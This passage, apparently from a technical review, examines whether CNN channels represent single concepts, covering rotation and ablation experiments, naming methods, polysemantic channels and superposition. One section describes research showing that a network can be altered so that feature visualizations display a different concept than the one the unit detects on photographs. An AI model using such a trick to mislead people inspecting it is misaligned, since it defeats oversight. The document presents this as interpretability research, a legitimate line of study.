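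A channel's name can change when the network is retrained on a different task. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, 139 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer kept their names and 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. Of those 117, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. A channel named after an object may therefore respond partly to simpler properties that several objects share, such as a white, streaky texture.

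### The rotation experiment

Naming channels would mean little if arbitrary mixtures of channels matched concepts just as well. Earlier researchers had reported no difference in interpretability between single channels and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested this claim in 2017, and their experiment is the main evidence that channels are meaningful units.

Bau et al. (2017) took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and applied a random rotation $Q$ of the 256-dimensional space, so that each new channel was a random combination of all the old ones. Applying $Q^T$ before the next layer would undo the rotation and leave the network's outputs exactly the same. Yet when they ran Network Dissection on the rotated channels, they found 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger rotations reduced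 it more.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and another trained on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. To check whether a network could learn from rotated channels, they retrained the fully connected layers of an AlexNet whose accuracy was 50.3%. Its accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original channels and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotated channels therefore contain the same information in an equally usable form, but far fewer of them match a concept.

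The rotation is an instance of the remixing described above. It removes most of AlexNet's nameable channels, leaving one-fifth as many unique detectors, but would not change any Grad-CAM heatmap. This gives a measured example of the difference between the claims about position and content.

The experiment also shows a weakness in judging channels by their top images. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activated a rotated channel looked highly consistent, but the channel's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original channel. Someone who looked only at the top images might have accepted both channels as detectors of the concept.

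The result may arise because the ReLU acts on each channel separately, so training favors aligning useful features with the channels. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while slightly raising accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its features more easily.

But random rotations are a weak baseline. The squared weights of a unit direction in 256 dimensions add up to 1, so a random direction gives each channel a weight of about 1/16. Even if one channel detected snow perfectly, a random direction would mostly reflect the other 255. The experiment shows that channels match concepts better than random directions do. It does not show that they match concepts better than carefully chosen directions would, or that each channel has only one meaning.

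### Removing channels

A channel could match a concept without the network using it. Ablation can test for this by setting the channel to zero and measuring what the network can no longer do.

Removing one channel from a network can greatly reduce its accuracy on specific classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. Researchers had earlier found that removing a channel that responds selectively to one class hurt overall accuracy no more than removing any other channel, and concluded that studying such channels might be misleading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that finding but also measured accuracy on individual classes. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, removing one channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel"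 and by 15 on "bedroom". With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of these drops may be chance, because the largest of 365 changes is likely to be big even if removal has no systematic effect. But the affected classes matched the images that activated each channel most, which chance would not explain. For example, removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed the five most important channels for a class, its accuracy fell by about 28% on average, while removing random channels made almost no difference.

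They also examined which properties of a channel predict the damage. Channels that responded selectively to one class caused the largest drops on a single class. A good match with a named concept also predicted damage, but less strongly. They suggest that channels with a clear concept spread their contribution over many classes.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a VGG-19 layer hurt some classes much more than others, and that removing certain groups of filters even raised accuracy.

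In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues related the names of channels to the effects of ablating them. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to distinguish that class from all the others. They computed the ranking on training images, and used separate validation images to measure the effect of removing groups of channels. The four most important channels for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

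| Channels removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top 20 channels left the network hardly able to recognise ski resorts, but it did almost as well as before on scenes in general. With only those 20 channels left, it still recognised ski resorts but almost nothing else. The pattern held for other classes. Removing the 20 most important channels lowered single-class accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6% on average.

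These results show that the network relies on small groups of channels for each class. They are weaker evidence that channels are the natural units, because removing a mixture of channels can have the same effect. In a network with global average pooling and a linear layer, the score for "ski resort" depends on the image only through one direction, the one set by that class's weights. This direction is usually a mixture of all the channels, and removing it would make the score the same for every image. Ablations support channels in particular only if removing channels does more damage than removing the same number of rotated directions, or if the channels' names predict which classes the ablation will harm.

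A channel's name does seem to predict which class the network recognizes less accurately when that channel is removed. Snow matters for ski resorts, and beds matter for bedrooms. However, a channel that responded to ski resorts as a whole would also overlap with snow, and removing it would reduce accuracy on the same class.

Experiments on image generators avoid this ambiguity because the effect is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues also dissected a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on photographs of churches to turn random numbers into realistic images. When they removed 20 channels that matched trees, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared and other objects stayed intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 channels for doors added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky.

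This is good evidence that groups of channels in a generator control a particular kind of object. Single channels were less reliable. In a generator of kitchen images, the activation of one window channel predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture contained a large window, and some pictures had windows even when the channel was inactive. The results also may not carry over to classifiers, which map images to classes instead of generating images.

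### Predicting channel weights from descriptions

If channels correspond to properties such as "yellow throat", a description of an animal should predict which channels matter for recognising it. Selvaraju and colleagues tried this in *Choose Your Neuron*. Each animal class came with a list of attributes, 85 for a dataset of 50 kinds of mammal and 312 for a dataset of 200 bird species. They trained a linear map $W$ to turn the attribute list $k_c$ of a class into its vector of Grad-CAM channel weights $a_c$, by minimizing

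$$1 - \frac{(W k_c)\cdot a_c}{\lVert W k_c\rVert\,\lVert a_c\rVert}$$

which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. For classes left out of this training, the predicted and actual weights had average rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.5.

They then used the map to build classifiers for animals the network had never seen. They predicted a new class's channel weights from its attributes, then adjusted a new output of the network until its actual Grad-CAM weights matched the prediction. They scored the result by the harmonic mean of the accuracies on old and new classes, which is high only if both accuracies are high. With VGG-16, the method scored 48.1% on the mammals and 37.0% on the birds, compared with 42.6% and 36.0% for the best competing method. With ResNet-101, it scored 40.5% on the mammals and 27.7% on the birds, below the best competing scores of 42.3% and 34.5%.

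A second map, trained in the opposite direction, turns channel weights into attributes. From a prediction's weights, it produces an explanation such as "has throat colour yellow". For the birds, the highest-scoring attributes included 83.9% of those that annotators had assigned to the image. The map can also name a single channel, without any pixel labels, when its input is 1 for that channel and 0 for all others.

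The results show that the layer contains information about the attributes, but they could hold even if no single channel represented an attribute. Rotating the channels would rotate every vector $a_c$ in the same way, and rotating $W$ to match would leave the training error unchanged. The new classifiers would work as well as before, but the names would belong to different mixtures of the original channels. The method's success is therefore evidence about the whole set of channel weights, and the channel names need separate support, such as the rotation experiment.

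### Free descriptions in place of fixed labels

Network Dissection can only choose from a list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this limit with a method called MILAN, which writes a phrase for each channel. They collected 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks and trained a captioning model on them. For a new channel, the model receives the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. Among the likely phrases $d$ for these regions $E$, MILAN chooses the one that maximizes

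$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.2. The second term penalizes phrases that people would use for many channels, which favours "grass around animals" over "grass".

MILAN's descriptions matched human descriptions better than Network Dissection's did in all four networks tested, on a standard measure of text similarity. MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24 for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and 0.31 and 0.22 for a ResNet trained on Places365. But the human descriptions are also based only on the top images, so agreement with them measures how well a phrase summarizes those images. MILAN's descriptions can also omit things that appear in the images. For a channel that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes.

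### TextCAM

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, combine channel descriptions with the weights of a CAM-style method to produce words for a particular heatmap. They rely on CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, so that a photograph of a red ball lies close to the words "red ball". The method works as follows:

1. For each channel, find the training images with the highest and the lowest average activation.
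2. Convert these images to CLIP vectors and use linear discriminant analysis to find the direction $p_k$ that best separates the two groups. This direction serves as the description of the channel.
3. For the image to be explained, multiply each channel's description by its channel weight $w_k^c$ and its mean activation $a_k$, and add up the results:

$$T_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, a_k\, p_k$$

4. Choose a few words from a prepared vocabulary whose CLIP vectors together come closest to $T_c$, with a penalty for words of similar meaning.

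Because TextCAM includes the activations, an inactive channel contributes nothing to the words, unlike in the bookstore example. TextCAM can also group the channels by the word they fit best and draw a separate heatmap for each group. For an egret, the heatmaps for "long-necked" and "feathered" highlighted different parts of the bird.

Zhao and colleagues tested TextCAM on simple computer-generated scenes, using two linear classifiers on top of the same frozen network. One distinguishes cubes from balls and the other distinguishes red from blue. For an image of a blue cube and another of a red ball, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical because both highlighted the object. TextCAM's words distinguished the classifiers, giving "cube" for shape and "blue" for colour on the first image, and "ball" and "red" on the second. On 100 test images per classifier, its top word was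 correct every time.

Both classifiers used the same positions, so their nearly identical heatmaps are not a fault in Grad-CAM. They are the clearest example of how little a faithful heatmap may show about content.

The perfect score for the words is less impressive than it sounds, because TextCAM chose from only six words. It is also not evidence that single channels have a clear meaning. Suppose channel A responds to red things and cubes, and channel B to red things and balls. On a red cube, A has an activation of 2 and B of 1. If the colour classifier gives both channels a weight of 1, the sum of the descriptions is

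$$2(\text{red} + \text{cube}) + (\text{red} + \text{ball}) = 3\,\text{red} + 2\,\text{cube} + \text{ball}$$

and the top word is "red". If the shape classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1, the sum is red + 2 cube − ball, and the top word is "cube". Both answers are correct, yet neither channel stands for a colour or a shape. Adding up many channels can cancel what is wrong with each of them, so TextCAM's words for a whole prediction deserve more trust than its description of any one channel.

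The descriptions also depend on what CLIP can distinguish in the training images. If a channel responds to the texture of snow, its top images will probably show mountains and skiers too, and the direction that separates those images from the rest may reflect any of the three. The same problem affects a test in which Zhao and colleagues trained networks on different kinds of pictures. TextCAM produced mostly shape words for sketches and relatively more colour words for clip art. This would be expected if the networks relied on different properties, but sketches also have little colour for CLIP to describe.

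Zhao and colleagues also ablated channels in a classifier trained to recognise cubes, balls and cylinders. In the training images, 90% of the objects of each shape had the same colour. They trained a linear classifier to recognise colours from the same channels and used it to identify the 175 of 2,048 channels most important for colour. Setting these to zero raised the shape classifier's accuracy from 75.7% to 84.3% on test images in which colour gave no clue to shape. The top words shifted from colours to shapes, and the Grad-CAM maps remained stable.

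Zhao and colleagues conclude that the ablation made the classifier rely less on colour. But accuracy also rose on images with the original colour pattern, from 87.7% to 95.3%, and the gap between the two sets of images only fell from 12 points to 11. If the classifier had largely stopped using colour, the gap should have narrowed much more. Setting the 175 channels to zero improved accuracy, but there is little sign that it did so by reducing the reliance on colour. Setting 175 randomly chosen channels to zero would be a useful comparison.

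## Testing whether a channel stands for one thing

Suppose Network Dissection has named a channel "bullring", and the name appears in an explanation because the channel has a high Grad-CAM weight. Before relying on the name, a reader can test whether it covers what activates the channel, whether the channel also responds to unrelated things, whether another direction in activation space would match the concept better, and whether the network depends on the channel. Channels do better than chance on most of these tests, but their names often leave out much of what they do.

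### Does the name cover what the channel does?

Network Dissection names a channel after a concept when the masks of the channel's strongest activations and the labelled regions of the concept have an IoU above 0.04. Channels that behave very differently can reach this score. Suppose a channel's masks cover 10,000 pixels in total. If the labelled horses cover 250,000 pixels and every mask pixel lies on a horse, the IoU is 10,000/250,000, or 0.04. If the horses cover only 10,000 pixels and overlap with the masks in 770 of them, the IoU is 770/19,230, which is also 0.04. "Horse" is a good name for the first channel, even though its masks miss most of the horse pixels, but a bad name for the second, because 92% of its strongest activations lie on something else. Reporting the share of mask pixels that fall on the concept would distinguish the two channels.

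Many of the concept names given to channels have scores close to the cut-off. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. When they matched each channel to its best single concept, the mean IoU was only 0.059.

They then looked for better descriptions by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts from single concepts, adds one concept at a time and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. For one channel, "water" has an IoU of 0.14, "water OR river" has 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has 0.16. A single-concept label can also be misleading. Another channel has an IoU of 0.05 with "bullring", just high enough to receive that label, but a formula of ten concepts, including baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluding football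 fields, reaches 0.17. The channel responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was only the best single match on the list.

With formulas of up to ten concepts, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099, and formulas longer than that added little. Some of this increase is automatic, because the search lengthens a formula only when that raises the score. An IoU of 0.099 is still a loose fit. If a channel's masks and the region described by the formula were the same size, only 18% of each would overlap the other. Mu and Andreas suggest that the remaining mismatch may come from noisy activations, channel errors or concepts that the dataset does not label.

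Many channels and concepts have no match. In the crowd-worker study mentioned earlier, people could not describe 62 of the 256 AlexNet channels. When Bau and colleagues dissected the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 in 2020, about 95% of their 1,825 concepts had no channel named after them. Most would have lacked one anyway, because the layer has only 512 channels. The network may also represent a concept with several channels together, so the lack of a channel named after it is no evidence that the network ignores it.

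### Does the channel respond to one thing?

A polysemantic channel responds strongly to two or more unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. One channel responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. A word-based explanation that named the first channel "wild boar" would also report a boar in pictures of lipstick, though the heatmap could still be correct.

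Mu and Andreas estimated how common such channels are by inspecting a random sample of 128 channels and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 40 channels, or 31%, responded to at least some unrelated concepts. One of their examples matched "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". The other 88 had learned a meaningful combination:

- In 50 channels, the words belonged together, as in "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower".
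- In 28 channels, the words seemed unrelated but the images shared a visual pattern. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a channel that responded to vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.
- In 10 channels, the formula narrowed a concept down, as with water that is not blue.

The 28 channels in the middle group would look polysemantic to anyone who read only the words. Some of the 40 may also respond to a shared pattern that nobody recognised. The 31% estimate therefore depends on the judges, and it comes from one layer of one network.

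*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, uses a stricter standard, calling a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour on both. Pictures of the strongest responses establish only the first condition. Testing the second for the lipstick and boar channel would mean ablating it and checking whether the scores for both classes change.

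The images that activate a channel most strongly can also omit something else it responds to. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images each of lipstick and wild boars, and a channel's activation averages 10 on lipstick and 7 on boars, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The nine strongest images will almost certainly all show lipstick, even though the channel also responds strongly to boars. The boars would appear in a sample from further down the ranking.

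The images that activate a channel most strongly also show little about how often it fails to activate when its concept is present. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) took the AlexNet channel that best matched "dog" and measured its IoU on each image separately. The score was zero on many images of dogs, often because no activation exceeded Network Dissection's threshold. Pooling all the images into one score hides these failures. Fong and Vedaldi recommend showing examples from every tenth of the distribution instead of only the top. For "dog" and "airplane", the best single channel produced interpretable masks only in the higher tenths.

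### What people can predict from the strongest images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tests whether people understand a channel well enough to predict its behaviour. A participant sees nine images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images they think activates it more strongly. Guessing would be correct half the time.

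The study covered 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks, from GoogLeNet to recent convolutional networks and vision transformers. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks. In the easiest version, the two new images were the most and least activating of the remaining candidates. People were right about 80% of the time for every network, so the example images contained useful information about the channels.

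Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to understand. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and the latest architectures appeared to do slightly worse. Zhou, Bau and colleagues had found more concept detectors in ResNet than in GoogLeNet, but they counted the different concepts that a layer's channels match. That count can be higher even if a randomly chosen channel is no easier to understand.

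Zimmermann and colleagues then tested two ResNet-50 networks with a harder version of the task. They kept the same example images but took the new images from less extreme parts of the activation range. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and further at the 95th and 85th. Channels that people understood well in the easy version were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder ones.

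The weaker images might belong to a separate group to which the channel responds for a different reason. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top, so they conclude that the test remained fair. But a single peak does not rule out polysemantic channels. In the example above, lipstick and boars could produce overlapping activations, especially once the many images that show neither are included.

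Grad-CAM also uses weaker activations, so a channel name that describes only the top 1% of images may be wrong for the photograph being explained. The explanation should therefore show the channel's activation on that photograph beside the name, along with dataset images that activate the channel to a similar degree.

### Generated pictures of what a channel detects

Another way to name a channel is to generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. This technique, called feature visualization, usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues found that such images helped people less than natural photographs did in every network where they tested both. With new images from the 99th percentile of activation, people who saw generated images did little better than chance.

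Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make these pictures show almost anything. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. A separate classifier $E$ gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a generated image. With a large constant $k$, the new unit $A$ is

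$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = \mathrm{ReLU}(B + C)$$

For a photograph, $B$ is zero and $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During feature visualization, $C$ is zero and $A$ behaves like the donut unit, so the picture shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to change the visualizations of the whole last layer, and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 channels in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualizations without changing its accuracy.

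Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1, since few people who examine a heatmap are dealing with a network built to deceive them. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by real photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a generated image differed from those for photographs of its class about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the later layers. The test used the class units at the end of the network, whose correct meaning is known, so it does not directly measure how misleading generated images are for channels in the middle.

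Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a function's highest and lowest points are not enough to predict its other values. Suppose a channel has its minimum activation, 0, on a blank image and its maximum on a picture of a dog. Without further knowledge of the network, these two facts do not determine whether its activation on a photograph of a boar is closer to the minimum or the maximum. The theorem covers the worst case, and people's 80% accuracy with natural examples shows that real channels are more predictable. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with images from the dataset.

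A more recent automated test also used generated images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot with 100 randomly chosen neurons, in which the evaluator found a consistent meaning for only 28%. Poor images may explain some of the failures, but they are unlikely to explain all of them, because directions found by sparse autoencoders, which the next section describes, did much better under the same protocol.

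### Is the channel better than another direction?

The earliest challenge to naming channels came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They collected the images that most activated single units in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, then did the same for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. For example, the digits that most activated one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that single units have no special status.

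Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that randomly rotating AlexNet's channels removed 80% of the unique concept detectors, which appears to contradict this, but the two experiments measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged a few top images by eye and acknowledged that this kind of inspection does not explain the behaviour on other images. Network Dissection compares the strongest activations with labels across the whole dataset.

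The top images for almost any direction would resemble one another, because images with similar content tend to produce similar activations in a trained network. The few images that lie furthest along a random direction are therefore likely to have similar activations and similar content. Further down the ranking, many different combinations of activations can give the same weighted sum, so the images no longer share a meaning. Coherent top images are thus weak evidence for naming either a channel or a direction.

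Fong and Vedaldi compared channels with directions chosen to match a concept. For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they trained a set of weights $w_k$ on all the channels of a layer to predict the concept's region:

$$M(x,y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_k(x,y) > T_k\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 where the channel exceeds its threshold $T_k$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1. They also used the training images to choose the best single channel for each concept, then compared it with the combination on separate validation images. In a second task, they predicted only whether each of 1,189 concepts was present somewhere in the image. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel in AlexNet.

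| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's region | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Detecting the concept in an image | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or very small objects, which made the weights hard to learn. For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best channel. A combination has an advantage because a single channel is a combination with one non-zero weight. Testing on validation images ensures that the improvement doesn't come merely from memorizing the training images, but it doesn't show that the network uses the combination.

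Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed only some of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. When they limited the number of channels, scores for marking where a concept appears peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Scores for detecting whether a concept was present improved little beyond about 15 channels for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories.

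These results fit together if a concept's direction is mostly a combination of a few channels. Suppose the direction in a 256-channel layer has equal weights on eight channels and zero on the rest. Its cosine similarity with each of those eight channels is $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35, compared with a typical value of about 1/16, or 0.06, for a random direction. Each of the eight channels is therefore a much better detector than a random direction, as in the rotation experiment, but the full combination is better still, as Fong and Vedaldi found. They also report that channels matching a concept well on their own tended to receive larger weights in the combination. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, this correlation was significant for about 82% of concepts.

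Channels also contribute to more than one concept. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15% of the channels were each the best match for at least 20 concepts in the region task. This is partly because every concept must have a best channel and the layer has far fewer channels than there are concepts, so the average channel had to be the best match for 10.7 of them. In the last layer, one channel marked sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as a detector for the torsos of farm animals. Farm-animal torsos are arguably a single, more general concept, so matching several concepts does not by itself make a channel polysemantic.

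### Does the network depend on the channel?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether channels that respond mainly to one class matter more to the network. They averaged each channel's activation over the images of each class and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

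where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean activation over all the other classes. A channel with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that is active for only a single class scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then set each channel to zero and measured how much the network's overall loss on test images increased.

Selective channels were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage from ablation was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating highly selective channels had no more effect than ablating others.

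Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran the ablations described in the previous section in reply to this result. They showed that removing a channel can reduce accuracy on single classes with little effect on overall accuracy, so the two findings are compatible. A test of whether a channel deserves the name "bed" should therefore measure accuracy on the classes whose images contain beds.

Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a channel stands for one thing. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and a channel has an average activation of 10 on lipstick and on wild boars and 0 on everything else. The mean over the 999 classes other than lipstick is then about 0.01 and the selectivity is 0.998, although the channel is polysemantic. A channel that detects only fur could score much lower because many classes of animal have fur. If five of a network's ten classes had fur, and the channel's average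 activation was 10 on those and 0 on the others, its selectivity would be 0.38. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not examine selectivity for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study by Ukita that examined selectivity for the orientation of lines and found that removing the most selective units harmed accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

Ablation can also underestimate a channel's importance. If two channels carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect even though the network uses that information, while removing both may leave it unable to recognise a class. Morcos and colleagues found signs of such redundancy when they trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of channels better than the five that did worst.

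The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a channel at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero. A report of an ablation should state the value used, because the two versions give the rest of the network different inputs.

Ablation is also limited because it removes a channel from a network that learned to work with it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos instead penalized class selectivity during training to test whether networks need selective channels. They found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural image corruptions. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), increasing selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, and selectivity is important for learning in the first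 epochs. These experiments concern what kind of channels a network should learn, so ablation remains the more direct test of whether a trained network uses a particular channel.

Mu and Andreas instead tested whether the names could predict how to change the network's output. They chose channels with a large weight for a class and pasted objects named in those channels' formulas into photographs, which changed the network's predictions in expected ways. ResNet-18 was also more accurate on images that activated channels with a higher IoU, with a correlation of 0.31. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, because the channels that were easiest to describe had learned crude shortcuts. A clear name therefore doesn't show that a channel helps the network get the right answer.

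### Superposition

Superposition is one explanation of why channels respond to several things. According to this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. A small example with three features and two channels shows how this can work. Suppose snow activates only channel 1, wheels activate only channel 2, and dogs activate both. Each feature is either present or absent at a position. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations, the next layer can recover the features with

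$$\text{snow} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \quad \text{wheel} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1), \quad \text{dog} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

| Present at the position | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Snow | Wheel | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snow and wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are correct, although neither channel stands for one thing. Channel 1 responds to snow and dogs, and channel 2 to wheels and dogs. In the last row, snow and a wheel together produce the same channel values as a dog, so the network makes a mistake. This matters little if the combination is rare. If snow and wheels each appeared at 1% of positions, independently of each other, they would appear together at only one position in 10,000. Features that are usually absent are therefore the easiest to store in shared channels.

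A heatmap can still be correct in such a layer. Suppose the network ends in global average pooling and the class "ski resort" gives the two channels weights of 1 and −1. The map is then 1 where there is snow, 0 where there is a dog and −1 where there is a wheel, so only the snow stays bright after the ReLU. But a written explanation that labeled channel 1 "dog" would include a dog as evidence for a ski resort.

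A layer with 256 channels can hold many more than 256 features, because random directions in 256 dimensions overlap very little. Fong and Vedaldi give a reason to expect something like this: a network probably needs to represent many more concepts than a layer has channels.

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks in 2022 and showed that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations. The evidence for large networks is less direct. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons don't prove it. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found that such neurons arose even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

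### Why ReLU favours alignment with channels

If a layer only computed weighted sums of its inputs, training would not favor one set of directions over another, because the next layer could undo any rotation. A ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the choice of directions matters.

Suppose two features have strengths $a$ and $b$, and each has its own channel. Strengths of (3, 1) for one image and (4, 0) for another pass through the ReLU unchanged, so the images remain distinguishable. If the channels are rotated by 45 degrees before the ReLU, they contain $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. The first image then gives (2.83, −1.41) and the second gives (2.83, −2.83). The ReLU turns both into (2.83, 0), so later layers process the two images identically.

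Training can avoid this loss by aligning features with channels. Barez and colleagues describe the channel axes of such a layer as a privileged basis, meaning that the network's computation treats them differently from other directions. The AlexNet rotation experiment avoided the loss by rotating the activations after the ReLU.

The preference for channels is only partial. In the example, a large enough bias would keep the rotated values above zero and preserve the difference. Overlapping features also interfere little if they rarely appear together. Channels should therefore match concepts better than random directions do, though many should still mix several concepts, and the experiments found roughly this.

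In transformers, each layer's feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each of its units separately, so those units have a privileged basis. The patch tokens that pass from layer to layer do not go through such a function, and Barez and colleagues see no comparable reason for concepts to align with their entries. A Grad-CAM map computed from patch tokens may still show the right positions, but there is less reason to expect each token entry, which Grad-CAM treats as a channel, to stand for one concept.

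### The view in reviews from 2026

Reviews from 2026 treat mixed units as normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists polysemantic neurons among the field's fundamental challenges and adds that overlapping features can interfere with one another, making an intervention's effect hard to predict. Barez and colleagues write that researchers have increasingly moved from single neurons to other units of analysis. Both reviews mainly cover language models, so their conclusions apply to image classifiers only as far as the vision experiments support them.

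Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" for any structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept and affects the network's behaviour, whether it lies in one neuron or across many. They accept that a single neuron can represent a concept where the basis is privileged, which is compatible with Bau and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that many interpretable units emerge in vision networks during training. The disagreement is mostly about how much researchers can learn by studying units one at a time. Some recent methods, such as *DUNE* (2026), start from the existing channels. *DUNE* splits a mixed channel into parts that add up to the original.

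## Replacing mixed channels with other units

A channel that responds to both lipstick and wild boars can still contribute to a correct heatmap, so someone who only wants to locate the evidence in an image doesn't need to replace it. But an explanation in words needs units that each represent one concept. Methods for obtaining such units range from splitting a single channel to learning a new set of directions for the whole layer.

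### Splitting a channel inside the network

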